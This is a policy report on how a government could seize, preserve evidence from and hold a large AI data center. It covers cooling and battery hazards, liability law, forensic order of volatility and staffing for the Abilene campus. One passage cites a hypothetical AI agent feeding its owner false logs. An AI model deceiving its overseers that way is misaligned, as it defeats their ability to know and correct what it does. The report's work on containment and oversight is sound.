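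Manufacturers ship these racks by truck, so transport alone doesn't have to damage them. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that a Vera Rubin rack can be running 47 minutes after the truck arrives. But that rack is new, comes in suitable packaging and goes to a prepared site. Lenovo ships its GB300 racks without water and fills the pipes with pressurized nitrogen. A dry rack tolerates temperatures down to -40°C, but the minimum is 5°C with water inside and 10°C with a glycol mixture. Officers who loaded an undrained rack into an unheated truck in winter could freeze the water and crack the metal plates that cool the processors.

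### The Daejeon fire

The National Information Resources Service in Daejeon housed computers for South Korean ministries and local governments. On the evening of September 26, 2025, technicians there disconnected a backup battery module to move it, and a lithium-ion battery exploded. ESS News' *South Korea hit by 'digital Pearl Harbor'* reported that the fire burned for almost 22 hours.

The batteries dated from 2012 and 2013 and were past their recommended ten-year life, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Another Lithium Battery Accident... Industry on High Alert*. Lithium batteries produce their own oxygen as they burn. The building's gas system went off but could not put out the fire, as The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* explained, and firefighters limited their use of water to protect the computers.

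The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reported that 95 of the destroyed systems had backups. The exception was G-Drive, where each official could store up to 30 gigabytes of work files. It held 858 terabytes, and a ministry source said it was too large to back up.

Recovery took 95 days, until about the end of December. Officials later raised the number of affected services to 709, and about 450 were working again by October 23, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). That left about 259 still down, far more than the 96 systems the fire had destroyed. Many machines that didn't burn apparently stayed off for weeks, perhaps because they relied on damaged equipment, power or cooling. The FBI's DigitalOne raid may also have kept servers that agents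 left behind offline.

South Korea's state auditors published their findings in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the original contractor had hired another company, which passed the work to two unlicensed firms. Those firms did not turn off the power to the battery rack first. The data center knew outside workers were coming but did not check their licenses. Five months before the fire, one of its officials had refused a fire safety inspection, saying the server rooms were a security zone.

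The auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), including costs to society. The data center's earlier estimate was about a sixth of that. By October 2025, five people were under investigation for professional negligence.

Officers searching a data center would seldom need to touch its batteries. But to make sure the power in a hall stayed off, they might disconnect its backup supply, which is the job that went wrong in Daejeon. They would also probably rely on outside contractors. A qualified electrician can isolate the batteries at a switch without moving them.

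### When the gas breaks the disks

Many data centers put out fires with gas because water ruins electronics. On September 10, 2016, a test of the gas system at ING Bank's main data center in Bucharest destroyed dozens of hard drives. A hard drive reads data from a spinning disk with a head that floats just above the surface, so strong vibration can damage it. Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center for 10 Hours* attributed the damage to the noise of the escaping gas. The bank's spokeswoman confirmed that the gas was responsible and said the drill had gone as designed.

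ING customers could not use their debit cards or bank online from 1 p.m. to 11 p.m. that Saturday. The outage affected more than a million people, according to DCD's *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center*, and the bank relied on a backup site nearby. iTnews' *Fire tests blow bank data centre offline* reported that the bank brought in 70 extra staff for the repairs.

PDC's *Fire suppression* describes silencers that the Swedish supercomputer center fitted to its gas nozzles to protect hard disks. AI racks are less vulnerable because the drives in GB300 trays are solid-state and have no moving parts, but the shared storage that holds training data and old checkpoints may still use hard drives.

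Officers could set off such a system themselves. PDC's smoke detectors draw in air and examine it with a laser, and detectors this sensitive might react to a power saw cutting through a door or cage. Staff can usually switch the automatic release to manual during such work if asked.

### Dangers to the officers

The gas works by lowering the oxygen in the room, so people should leave as soon as the alarm sounds. Some older systems use carbon dioxide, which can kill at the concentration needed to put out a fire.

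Electricity is a more constant hazard. The supply to a GB300 rack can reach 480 volts. The power bar inside the rack carries only about 50 volts, which is unlikely to give a serious shock, but a metal tool dropped across it could cause a violent flash and severe burns. Some newer sites will be more dangerous. Tom's Hardware reported on an NVIDIA demonstration of a cabinet that supplies racks with 800-volt direct current.

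Officers could also hurt themselves in ways that don't involve electricity. A rack can tip if someone slides out several heavy trays at once, so NVIDIA's guide says to anchor it and extend only one piece of equipment at a time. Processors stay hot after they stop running. Lenovo estimates the noise behind a working rack at 92 decibels, which is loud enough to drown out a radio or a shouted warning.

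NVIDIA says only technically qualified people should service its equipment. Lenovo requires customers to have equipment ready for a service visit, including a mechanical lift, an air compressor, a pump, two 30-liter tanks for coolant and a spill kit, so ordinary movers would be unsuitable.

Details also differ between versions of the same rack. HPE lists the front drives in its GB300 trays as safe to remove while the machine is running, but Lenovo lists its own as unsuitable for that. An officer trained on HPE's version could therefore damage data on Lenovo's. The operator's staff are the obvious people to ask if they are cooperative, but if they are suspects, the government could bring technicians from the manufacturer or another data center.

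### Leaving the machines or taking them

The restart times below are rough estimates for a single rack at a site with trained staff.

| Choice | Risk of damage | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the jobs but leave the machines on and cooled | Lowest | Minutes to an hour |
| Shut down in order and leave in place | Low, if the building stays dry and warm | An hour or more |
| Cut the power and leave in place | Moderate; unsaved work is lost and some parts may fail | Hours, or days if parts need replacing |
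| Remove the trays | Higher; static, dropped trays and damaged connectors | Days |
| Remove the whole rack | Highest | Days to weeks, and only at a suitable site |

Leaving the machines in place is better on both counts, but someone still has to look after them. If the owner stops paying and the building gets cold, the coolant can fall below its minimum temperature even if no one touches the rack.

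Removal has another drawback that did not exist in 2012, when police could plug a seized server into a wall socket in their laboratory. A GB300 tray needs liquid cooling and a 50-volt supply, and few evidence warehouses have either. Officers would not be able to test whether the machines still worked until they found another data center to put them in.

Taking only the switch trays might be a reasonable compromise. The nine trays weigh 17 kilograms each, and together make up about a tenth of the loaded rack's weight. Without them, the 72 GPUs could no longer work as one machine, although each compute tray could still run smaller jobs. Officers could therefore halt a training run and keep it from resuming quickly, and putting the trays back later would take little more than a full restart. Removing the trays would not stop a determined owner who had spares.

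### Who pays if something breaks?

In the United States, the owner often pays for hardware damaged in a seizure. Even if federal officers ignore the warning in *Ramirez* against needless destruction, the Supreme Court's decision in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) makes it very difficult to sue them individually for damages over constitutional violations.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but one of its exceptions covers claims that arise from law enforcement officers' detention of goods. In *Kosak v. United States* (1984), a man said customs officials had damaged art objects they seized from him, and the Supreme Court held that the exception barred his claim even if the officials had been careless. Congress narrowed the exception in 2000 for property seized for civil forfeiture. Owners can now claim for damage if they ultimately keep the property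 and are not convicted of a crime that could have led to its forfeiture.

The stated purpose of a seizure can determine who pays for damaged hardware. If agents drop a rack they seized as evidence, the owner probably has no negligence claim against the government, but the owner may have one if they seized the rack for civil forfeiture and later have to return it.

A neighboring tenant whose machines got wet would be in a different position, because officers never detained those machines. The government might then rely on an exception for decisions that involve official discretion, but courts have not settled how far that exception protects officers who carry out a search badly. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), which concerned an FBI raid on the wrong house in Atlanta, the Supreme Court sent the question back to a lower court.

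Owners have also argued that the Constitution entitles them to compensation for property taken for public use. That argument failed in *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008). Prosecutors had held an innocent wholesaler's prescription drugs as evidence until they expired, and a federal appeals court ruled that the government owed nothing. GPUs also lose much of their value within a few years, as faster ones appear, and an owner whose GPUs were held as evidence could expect the same result.

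Private companies that obtain a seizure have less protection. A company like Microsoft, which used trademark law against the Rustock botnet, normally has to post security with the court to cover losses from a wrongful order. The federal government doesn't have to do this when it seeks a restraining order. If an outside contractor breaks the equipment, the owner can generally sue the contractor, which gives officials another reason to check the contractor's license and insurance. The owner's insurance may not cover the damage, since commercial property policies commonly exclude seizure by government order.

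Anyone making a claim will have to prove that the machine worked beforehand. NVIDIA's management software can record the condition of each tray and its links, so a technician could save a report before the shutdown and run the same checks when the equipment comes back.

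## How is evidence preserved or lost in a seizure?

Officers can lose evidence in a data center by switching a machine off too early or leaving it connected for too long. Memory is erased when the power goes off, and it may hold the only available keys to encrypted drives. But while a machine stays on and connected, an administrator elsewhere can delete files, and any AI computation continues. The official guidance is generally to isolate a machine from the network, copy its memory and then copy its drives. Copying a model's weights can take minutes, but copying all the data at a large AI site could take most of a year. Investigators would therefore have to choose what to copy, and defendants might object to the choice.

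### What investigators would want from an AI site

In the Megaupload case, agents mainly needed users' files and business records. At an AI site, useful evidence would take more forms, and some of it would disappear even if no one tried to destroy it.

| Evidence | What it could show | How investigators could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of memory | Encryption keys, running programs, what an AI agent was doing at that moment | The power goes off |
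| Open network connections | Who was controlling the machines and where data was going | Someone cuts the network or restarts the machine |
| Job logs | Who started a training run, when, and on which processors | Software overwrites old entries |
| Access records | Who logged in or entered the room | Software overwrites them, or an intruder edits them |
| Checkpoints | How the model's abilities developed | Training software deletes older ones to save space |
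| Finished weights | What the model can do, and perhaps whether someone stole it | Anyone with the right password deletes them |
| Training code | What the developer was trying to build | The only copy is at another site |
| Training data | Whether the developer used illegal material | There is too much to copy |

Weights are hard to use without the code, which specifies how the numbers fit together. Job logs could settle legal questions, such as whether the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a system. The Act would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and the logs are the most direct record of how much computing power a developer used.

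### Collecting the most fragile data first

Investigators try to collect data in order of volatility, starting with the data that will disappear soonest. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), which engineers know as RFC 3227, gives a widely used version of this order. It starts with the small stores of data inside the processor. Next come main memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, then temporary files, disks, logs on other machines, the network layout and finally archives.

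Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence. A shutdown empties the memory and could run a routine that an intruder has altered to destroy files.

Capturing memory before cutting the power helps investigators find out what happened, but it lets a training run continue when cutting the power would stop it at once. One compute tray in a GB300 rack has nearly a terabyte of ordinary memory, which would take about 16 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte per second. A site with 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 of these trays. Each GPU also has up to 288 gigabytes of its own memory, so the GPUs together could hold almost 29 petabytes, more than Megaupload stored at Carpathia, according to the indictment.

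Investigators could learn nearly as much from one complete group of GPUs as from all of them, because many groups hold the same weights.

If officers have administrator access, they can avoid the conflict by having the operating system suspend the programs, which stops their work but keeps them in memory. Officers would have to do this on every machine in the training run at nearly the same time. If they suspended only some of the programs, the others would time out after several minutes and probably close, releasing their memory. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large training run during a search, so officers should not count on it working the first time.

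The value of the memory also depends on the case. A training run's latest checkpoint contains most of what the GPUs held when the software saved it, so if the memory is lost, investigators may lose little besides the encryption keys. But an AI agent's instructions and the text it is working on may exist only in memory. If the agent has been giving its owner false logs, as in the hypothetical case that Colgan and colleagues describe, the memory may be the only reliable record of what it was doing.

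### Locked drives and locked memory

Disk encryption scrambles the contents of a drive so that nobody can read them without a key. While a machine is running, it normally keeps the key in memory and unscrambles files as programs need them. If officers switch the machine off and cannot find another copy of the key, they may never be able to read the drive.

In *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition*, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic specialists, suggests several ways to access encrypted data. Examiners can capture the memory and look for the key later, or copy the files while the machine is running and the drive is unlocked. They can also search for written keys, ask the people who hold them, or use a court order to get them from another company. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can tie encrypted data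 to one machine. SWGDE advises against removing the drives from a machine set up this way.

Legal pressure can help where technical methods fail. In the United States, a company cannot withhold its keys by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because only individuals have that right. Courts disagree about whether they can force an individual suspect to reveal a password.

A self-encrypting drive encrypts data in its own circuits, with a key that never enters the computer's memory. It typically stays unlocked while it has power and locks when it loses power. Large sites may keep the unlocking passwords on a separate key server, possibly in another city. If officers disconnect a site from the network and then restart its machines, the passwords needed to unlock the drives could be unreachable.

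An administrator can also destroy the data on one of these drives by ordering it to replace its internal key. This takes moments and makes all the old data unreadable, no matter how much there is.

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the program's memory or blocks access to it, so even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read it. NVIDIA has offered this on data center GPUs since its H100 generation. If the customer has turned it on, an ordinary memory capture will produce encrypted data or nothing. Investigators would then need help from the customer or from whoever runs the service that supplies the program's keys.

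Physical possession of the machine may weaken this protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that records the traffic between a processor and its memory modules using less than $1,000 of equipment. Installing the equipment normally means switching the machine off first, so the attack would not save what was in memory when investigators arrived, though they might use it later to get keys from a key service.

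### Deletion and the timing of isolation

Anyone with an administrator's password can delete files remotely. In December 2025, US prosecutors accused twin brothers in Virginia of deleting about 96 databases containing government information, starting minutes after a federal contractor fired them. A developer's staff could delete evidence just as quickly if a receptionist warned them that the FBI had arrived.

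Deleting a file is much faster than copying it, because the computer usually removes only the record of the file's location. On a hard drive, the contents stay until something overwrites them, and an examiner who copies the whole drive can often recover them. Solid-state drives, which AI sites use for their speed, normally erase the contents soon after the file is deleted.

Officers should therefore isolate a site by the time they enter, preferably before anyone inside can make a call. Brezinski and Killalea warn, however, that disconnecting a machine may trigger a "deadman switch," a program that wipes evidence when it detects that the machine is off the network. Officers who suspect one could first freeze the programs on the most important machines or take a snapshot of the storage. A snapshot usually takes seconds and records the files as they are at that moment, so later deletions do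 not affect it.

Snapshots also help protect data from routine deletion inside the site, which isolation does not stop. If training software saves a checkpoint every hour and keeps only the last ten, a run that continues after officers arrive will replace all ten within ten hours. Someone with sufficient access can also delete snapshots, so officers would need to take over the administrator accounts.

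SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*, a 2025 draft, tells collectors to stop any deletion already under way. For a desktop computer, that means unplugging it. At an AI site, checkpoints are often in separate storage racks. Cutting power to the GPUs would end the training run and lose the data it held in memory, but the deletion could continue on the storage system.

### The recommended sequence

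None of this guidance is specific to AI data centers. SWGDE cautions that its acquisition practices may not suit complex disk arrays or complicated work on running machines. Its draft on collection suggests that collectors consult more experienced people if they find running encrypted systems, machines that host virtual servers, or large shared storage, all of which an AI site may well have.

The general principles are still useful. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), an international standard, divides the work into identifying evidence, collecting devices, acquiring data and preserving both. ACPO (2012), the association that then represented chief police officers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, set out four principles. Police should avoid changing data that a court may rely on. Anyone who has to work on the original data must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects. Officers must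 keep a record that would let an independent examiner repeat the work and get the same result. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for all of this. A British standards board reviewed the guide in 2021 and judged it still current.

Applied to a data center, the guidance suggests these steps:

1. Prepare the warrant and the tools. The Justice Department's manual, *Searching and Seizing Computers*, has investigators establish in the warrant application why they need to image machines and examine them elsewhere. They should bring their own software on media that nobody can alter, because an intruder may have tampered with the programs on the machines.
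2. Secure the people and the consoles. Officers move everyone they don't need away from the equipment, photograph the screens and keep logged-in sessions from locking.
3. Look for deletion in progress and stop it.
4. Isolate the machines, after considering whether a deadman switch is likely.
5. Capture the memory, along with lists of running programs and network connections.
6. Image the drives. Examiners use a write blocker, a device or program that lets them read a drive without changing it. If the drive is encrypted, they copy the files while it is unlocked.
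7. Verify each copy with a hash, a short code that software computes from the data.
8. Record who has custody of each item, and examine a working copy instead of the first one.

The second step can determine whether the remaining steps are worth doing. In October 2013, FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library. Two agents staged a quarrel behind him, and another took his laptop while it was open and logged in. If he had closed it, encryption might have kept the agents out.

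Capturing memory cannot fully comply with ACPO's rule against changing data, because the capture program takes up some memory. The machine also keeps working during the copying, so the first part of the copy may not match the last, an inconsistency examiners call smear. Freezing the running programs first would reduce it.

### Hashes and custody records

SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whether the data is one email or a petabyte. Changing a single character in the data changes the hash completely. The examiner computes one hash while making the copy and another when the copy is finished. If the two match, the copy contains what the examiner read, and anyone can repeat the test years later. SWGDE's draft recommends using more than one hashing method, in case someone finds two different files that produce the same hash.

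A matching hash does not prove that the original was genuine or that nobody changed it before copying began. It also cannot confirm that a copy matches a running machine, because the machine's data will have changed since the copy was made.

Hashes are less useful for tracing stolen models than for tracing pirated films, which people often upload unaltered. One more step of training changes nearly all of a model's weights, so a thief could give a stolen model a new hash almost immediately. Investigators would have to compare the weights directly, or test whether the suspect model behaves like the original.

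A chain-of-custody record lists everyone who has held an item. Each entry should identify the item, who handed it over, who received it, when, and why. In US courts, a gap in the record usually makes evidence less persuasive without excluding it. An officer can record the custody of one server on a paper form, but officers seizing 25,000 compute trays would probably have to start with the operator's list of serial numbers. If the operator was a suspect, they would need to check at least a sample of those numbers against the machines.

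### How long copying takes

Copying Megaupload's 25 petabytes at 10 gigabytes (80 gigabits) per second would have taken 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The agents finished in eight days. Copying everything in that time would have required an average speed of about 36 gigabytes per second.

That total includes servers that Carpathia Hosting had supplied outside Ashburn. If the Ashburn machines held an average share, they stored about 13 petabytes, and copying that in eight days would have required a rate of about 19 gigabytes per second.

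Storage was probably a bigger obstacle to copying the servers than speed. Agents would have needed more than 4,000 drives of 3 terabytes each, a large size at the time, just for Ashburn. Each server held an average of about 23 terabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied in a little over two days, and agents could have copied many servers at once.

An AI site holds some things that are much smaller than Megaupload's files and others that are much larger:

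| Data | Amount | Time at 10 gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights: 2 trillion at two bytes each | 4 terabytes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| A checkpoint from which training can resume | About 28 terabytes | 47 minutes |
| Filtered text for a large language model | About 60 terabytes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Megaupload's files at Carpathia | 25 petabytes | 29 days |
| Memory of 100,000 GPUs | 28.8 petabytes | 33 days |
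| All the storage behind Meta's Llama 3 training, if full | 240 petabytes | 278 days |

A full checkpoint is several times larger than the finished weights because it also contains running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. At about 14 bytes per weight instead of two, it would still fit on one of the largest hard drives now on sale, but a hard drive can record only about 250 megabytes per second, so filling it would take about 31 hours. To finish in under an hour, officers would need several fast solid-state drives working in parallel.

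Training data varies more in size. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At roughly four bytes each, they take up 60 terabytes, which is manageable. But developers filter that text from far larger collections, and images and video take up even more space. Carpathia's lawyers told the court in 2012 that the largest storage array in the world held 120 petabytes. Meta had twice that much storage for training Llama 3, spread over 7,500 servers.

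Meta's storage could deliver 2 terabytes per second, so the site's own machines could read all 240 petabytes in about 33 hours. Storing a complete copy would be harder for officers, since it would fill 8,000 drives of 30 terabytes each. Verifying the copy would also take time, because the examiner has to read all of it again.

Examining the data can cost far more than copying it. Carpathia's lawyers cited a 2011 civil case in which searching 12 terabytes was estimated to cost $1.2 million to $3.6 million. At the same rate, searching 25 petabytes would have cost at least $2.5 billion. Automated searches have become cheaper since then, but investigators still have good reason not to take everything.

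### When investigators copy only part

SWGDE accepts selective copying, which it calls targeted collection, when there is a lot of data or the legal authority is narrow. US courts also accept it. A warrant covers only what it describes, so agents get into more trouble for taking too much than for taking too little. In *United States v. Tamura* (1982), a federal appeals court ruled that officers with a warrant for particular business records violated the Fourth Amendment by taking boxes of other papers and refusing to return them. Brezinski and Killalea instead advise collecting too much when in doubt, but they were writing for administrators examining their own companies' systems.

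Courts have been less certain about complete copies of computers. In November 2003, Army investigators copied all the data on three hard drives belonging to Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, because they suspected two of his clients. They kept the copies, and in 2006 the tax authorities obtained a second warrant to search them for evidence against Ganias himself. A jury convicted him of tax evasion. Three appeals judges ruled in 2014 that keeping the unrelated files had violated his rights. In 2016 the full court upheld the conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith, but did not decide whether they could lawfully keep all the data for so long.

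Days after the first search, Ganias changed many of the accounting entries that prosecutors later showed the jury. The earlier versions survived only in the government's copies. Copying only the two clients' files would have protected his privacy but lost that evidence. The court also observed that a complete copy can help defendants, because their experts can use it to challenge what the government claims to have found.

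Megaupload's lawyers, by contrast, complained in the filing Techdirt quoted that the government had copied too little. Investigators can miss useful evidence even if they act in good faith. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a scientific review by the US standards agency, found that two examiners may pick out different parts of the relevant data, because there are often several ways to search for the same thing.

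US law gives defendants limited help when evidence is lost. Prosecutors must hand over favorable evidence that they have, but they generally do not have to gather it for the defense. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have identified an attacker. The Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate a defendant's rights unless the police acted in bad faith. In 2000, a newer DNA test on the remaining evidence cleared the convicted man.

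Megaupload's defendants would be in an even weaker position, because the U.S. government had given up custody of the servers before anyone deleted anything. At the hearing on April 13, 2012, the judge told all sides to negotiate over preserving the data for the defense and for possible civil suits. That June, the U.S. government (2012) told the court that it did not oppose giving Kyle Goodwin, the customer who wanted his files back, access to the 1,103 servers, but it objected to anyone else paying for it. It said that finding and returning his data would be "inordinately expensive" and that he could hire his own expert and reimburse Carpathia.

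At an AI site, investigators could reduce the risk of leaving useful evidence behind without copying everything. They could take the latest checkpoints, the code and the logs, and let the defense request a sample of the remaining data. They could also use the site's machines to compute a hash of every file before releasing the storage. At the speed Meta reported, this might take a day or two, and the list of hashes would need very little space. If a file that nobody had copied turned up later, the defense could use the list to prove that it was the same file that was on the site that day, although the list would not show what was in the file if it never turned up.

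## What would it take to hold an AI data center of the size built in 2026?

Holding one of the largest AI campuses would probably take a few hundred people, most of them guards, if officials switched the machines off and left them in place. Removing the machines would take a similar number of movers about a month and some 600 truckloads. These are estimates, because no government is known to have seized a site close to this size. Experts would be harder to find than guards or movers, since the people who know how to run such a site work for the companies that officials would be acting against. Officials would also be guarding model weights that their own government might want to use.

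### The Stargate campus in Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because the companies involved have confirmed much of its size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, lists eight buildings with about 103 megawatts each for computing equipment, or 824 megawatts in total. The planned floor space is about 4 million square feet (37 hectares), according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Crusoe is developing the campus and leasing it out, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In September an Oracle executive told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the buildings to its customer. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images that the other two were running by early November.

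The number of processors is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 GPUs, so eight similar buildings would hold 400,000. That matches the maximum reported in RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*, although the article calls the processors "NVL72 units." An NVL72 is a whole rack, and 400,000 racks would draw about 48 gigawatts, three times the combined electrical capacity for computing at all 99 AI data centers Epoch AI tracks.

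| Quantity | Working | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 400,000 GPUs ÷ 72 per rack | About 5,600 |
| Compute trays | 400,000 GPUs ÷ 4 per tray | About 100,000 |
| Weight of the racks | 5,556 racks at 1.36 to 1.5 tonnes each | 7,600 to 8,300 tonnes |
| Power for the whole site, including cooling | 824 megawatts × 1.4 | About 1,150 megawatts |

The 72 GPUs per rack and four per tray come from NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the GB200 rack. The lower weight is TechRadar's figure for that rack, and the higher one is for the newer GB300. The multiplier for cooling and other overhead is the default that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses for most owners. The resulting power is close to the 1.2 gigawatts w.media reports.

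Dividing the electrical power available for computing by 132 kilowatts per rack gives about 6,200 racks and 449,000 GPUs. Both figures are probably too high, because network switches and storage share the same supply. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimate for Abilene should be closer than most, since Crusoe's and Oracle's figures agree. The GPU count could be further off if the later buildings hold newer chips that draw more power.

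### Carrying the machines away

In 2019, eight employees of the manufacturer Cray spent 23 days removing Titan, once the world's fastest supercomputer, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. They moved 200 cabinets and related equipment, 430,000 pounds (195 tonnes) in all, into 15 trucks (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2020). Before that, a contractor had taken three days to drain the refrigerant, and workers had disconnected the electricity, locked off the water pipes and cut the network cables under the floor.

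Eight people working for 23 days is 184 worker-days, or slightly less than one per Titan cabinet. At that rate, Abilene's racks would take about 5,100 worker-days. But AI racks are heavier than Titan's cabinets, and scaling by weight gives 7,100 to 7,900 worker-days. A team of 200 would need between 26 and 39 days. The racks would fill roughly 580 to 640 trucks at 13 tonnes per truck, the same load as Titan's.

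A real seizure would probably take longer. Cray's employees knew the machine and had planned the job in advance, and they were sending it to be recycled, so it did not matter if cables were cut. Officers who might have to return the racks would need to label about 400,000 fast network connections, one for each GPU. Mission Critical reports that Titan's disposal involved more than 40 people from several organizations, or about four other people for each one moving cabinets. Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had only 96 water-cooled racks, but the laboratory was in less of a hurry, and HPCwire (2020) reported that dismantling it would take the first few months of the year.

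The government would then need somewhere to put the machines. Oak Ridge could not pass Titan on to another institution because its power and cooling would have cost too much, even though Titan used only 4 to 6 megawatts. Its data center manager added that a few of Titan's cabinets would have been worthless on their own. But a single AI rack with 72 modern GPUs is a valuable computer by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion, or about $5.6 million per rack including its share of the buildings. A truck carrying nine racks could hold up to $50 million worth of equipment, and officials would have to protect hundreds of these trucks in transit.

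Officers who mainly wanted the data could take just the storage. Oak Ridge National Laboratory retired a 250-petabyte storage system called Alpine in 2024 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024). Data Center Dynamics reported that staff had to pull out its 32,494 drives one at a time, which took all summer. But the drives filled only 40 cabinets, and at the rate Titan's cabinets were removed, eight people could have rolled those out whole in about five days.

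### Holding the machines where they are

Switching the machines off is much faster than moving them. If the operator's staff can send the shutdown commands from a control room, most of the remaining work is checking that every rack is off and locking its power supply. At five minutes per rack, this would take about 460 hours of work, which 60 people could finish in one shift.

Guarding the site afterward takes more people. Suppose officials station guards at four posts in each building and at eight more around the gates and power equipment, for a total of 40 posts. Each post needs about five people to cover every hour of the week, so the site would need about 200 guards, in addition to the technicians who look after the pumps, electrical systems and fire protection.

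Network isolation alone would need the fewest people. A team of 30 might be enough to close the places where fiber enters the campus and look for cellular and satellite links, while engineers at the carriers switched off their own ends. They could cut the connections in minutes, but would first need days or weeks to find out where the cables go. Because isolation would not necessarily stop a training run, it would mainly be useful for containing a system or keeping its weights from leaving.

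Officers could also take the nine switch trays from each rack and leave everything else. Abilene would have about 50,000 of these trays. They would weigh around 850 tonnes and fill about 65 trucks. If each rack took one person an hour, 100 people could do the job in a week.

All the figures in this comparison are estimates, and they assume that the operator cooperates.

| Method | People | Time to carry out | Time to reverse |
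|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation alone | About 30, plus carriers' engineers | Minutes, after days or weeks of preparation | Hours |
| Seizure in place | About 60 on the first day, then 200 guards and the usual technicians | One day | Days to two weeks |
| Removing the switch trays | About 100, plus guards | A week | One to two weeks |
| Removing every rack | About 200 movers, plus planners, drivers and guards | 26 to 39 days, probably longer | Three months to more than a year |

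The last estimate is based on how long the campus took to fill. Oracle began delivering racks to the first building in June 2025, and according to Epoch AI, that building became fully operational in late September. The eighth building followed about 13 months later. Crews refilling finished buildings could work on several at once, but they would also have to repair any equipment that broke while being removed and returned.

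Seizing the machines in place and isolating them from the network looks like a better way to stop a computation than removing them. The run stops on the first day either way, because movers have to turn a rack off before they can move it. Removal mainly prevents the owner from restarting the machines if the guards leave or a court releases the building. Officials could get much of that protection by taking the switch trays.

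### Who would do the work?

It is unclear which US agency would hold a seized data center. Skopenow (2026), a company that sells investigation software, reports that witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing in April 2026 said no single federal agency was clearly responsible for understanding risks to data centers or leading the response to attacks on them. The witnesses were not discussing seizures, but a government planning one would face the same uncertainty about who was in charge.

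The FBI would probably lead a criminal search. It has agents across the country and forensic examiners who can copy drives and memory, but running a liquid-cooled campus takes different skills. The US Marshals Service enforces federal court orders and manages property that the Justice Department has seized for forfeiture, often through contractors. The Marshals could guard the site for months but would have to hire someone to operate it.

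State troopers and the local sheriff could close roads and guard the perimeter. The National Guard has more people, including cyber units whose members often work for technology companies in civilian life. Federal law generally bars troops under the president's command, including Guard members called into federal service, from enforcing civilian law unless Congress has authorized it. The ban does not cover Guard members under a governor's command, so the governor of Texas could probably send them to Abilene more easily than the president could.

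Some of the government's best-qualified people work at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which operate large liquid-cooled supercomputers. Even those machines draw tens of megawatts, not hundreds, and the laboratories need their staff on site. The laboratories also rely on manufacturers for some of the heaviest work, as Oak Ridge did with Titan.

Officials would therefore depend on the companies' employees. At Abilene, the knowledge is probably split among Crusoe's technicians, who know the building; Oracle's technicians, who know the racks; and OpenAI's engineers, who know which jobs are running. Federal law lets officers bring civilians to help carry out a warrant as long as an officer is present. That covers willing experts from another company, but they would need time to learn the site. A hostile employee could do a lot of harm by turning one wrong valve or entering one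 wrong command, and even employees who wouldn't sabotage the site might resign.

A court-appointed receiver, like the one in the 3FN case, could solve part of this problem by keeping the staff on their existing contracts and answering to the court instead of the FBI. Employees might find that easier to accept than working for the agents who had raided their workplace. The court would need a civil case and a suitable candidate. A rival data center company would have the skills but also a reason to want the developer to fail. An accounting firm wouldn't have that conflict of interest, but it would lack the skills. The best arrangement might be a receiver with no stake in the industry who hires the existing operator and brings in outside engineers to check its work.

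The construction workforce is another source of skilled labor. Crusoe said in a post quoted by w.media that 7,000 electricians and other workers came to the Abilene site every day. If officials arrived during construction, they would also have to decide what to do with several thousand people who had keys, tools and vehicles on the campus.

### Several sites at once

To keep a developer from resuming a halted run elsewhere, officials might have to act at several campuses at once, possibly with a different owner at each. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Epoch AI also lists it as the user of machines that SpaceXAI owns at Colossus 1 in Memphis.

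The five largest sites in Epoch AI's directory are Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Together they have about 4,400 megawatts of computing power, 28% of the total at the 99 sites the directory tracks. At the staffing level estimated for Abilene, holding all five would take around 1,400 people. German police used more than 600 for CyberBunker alone, so a national government could find 1,400 officers. Finding five teams of technicians who could start on the same morning would be much harder.

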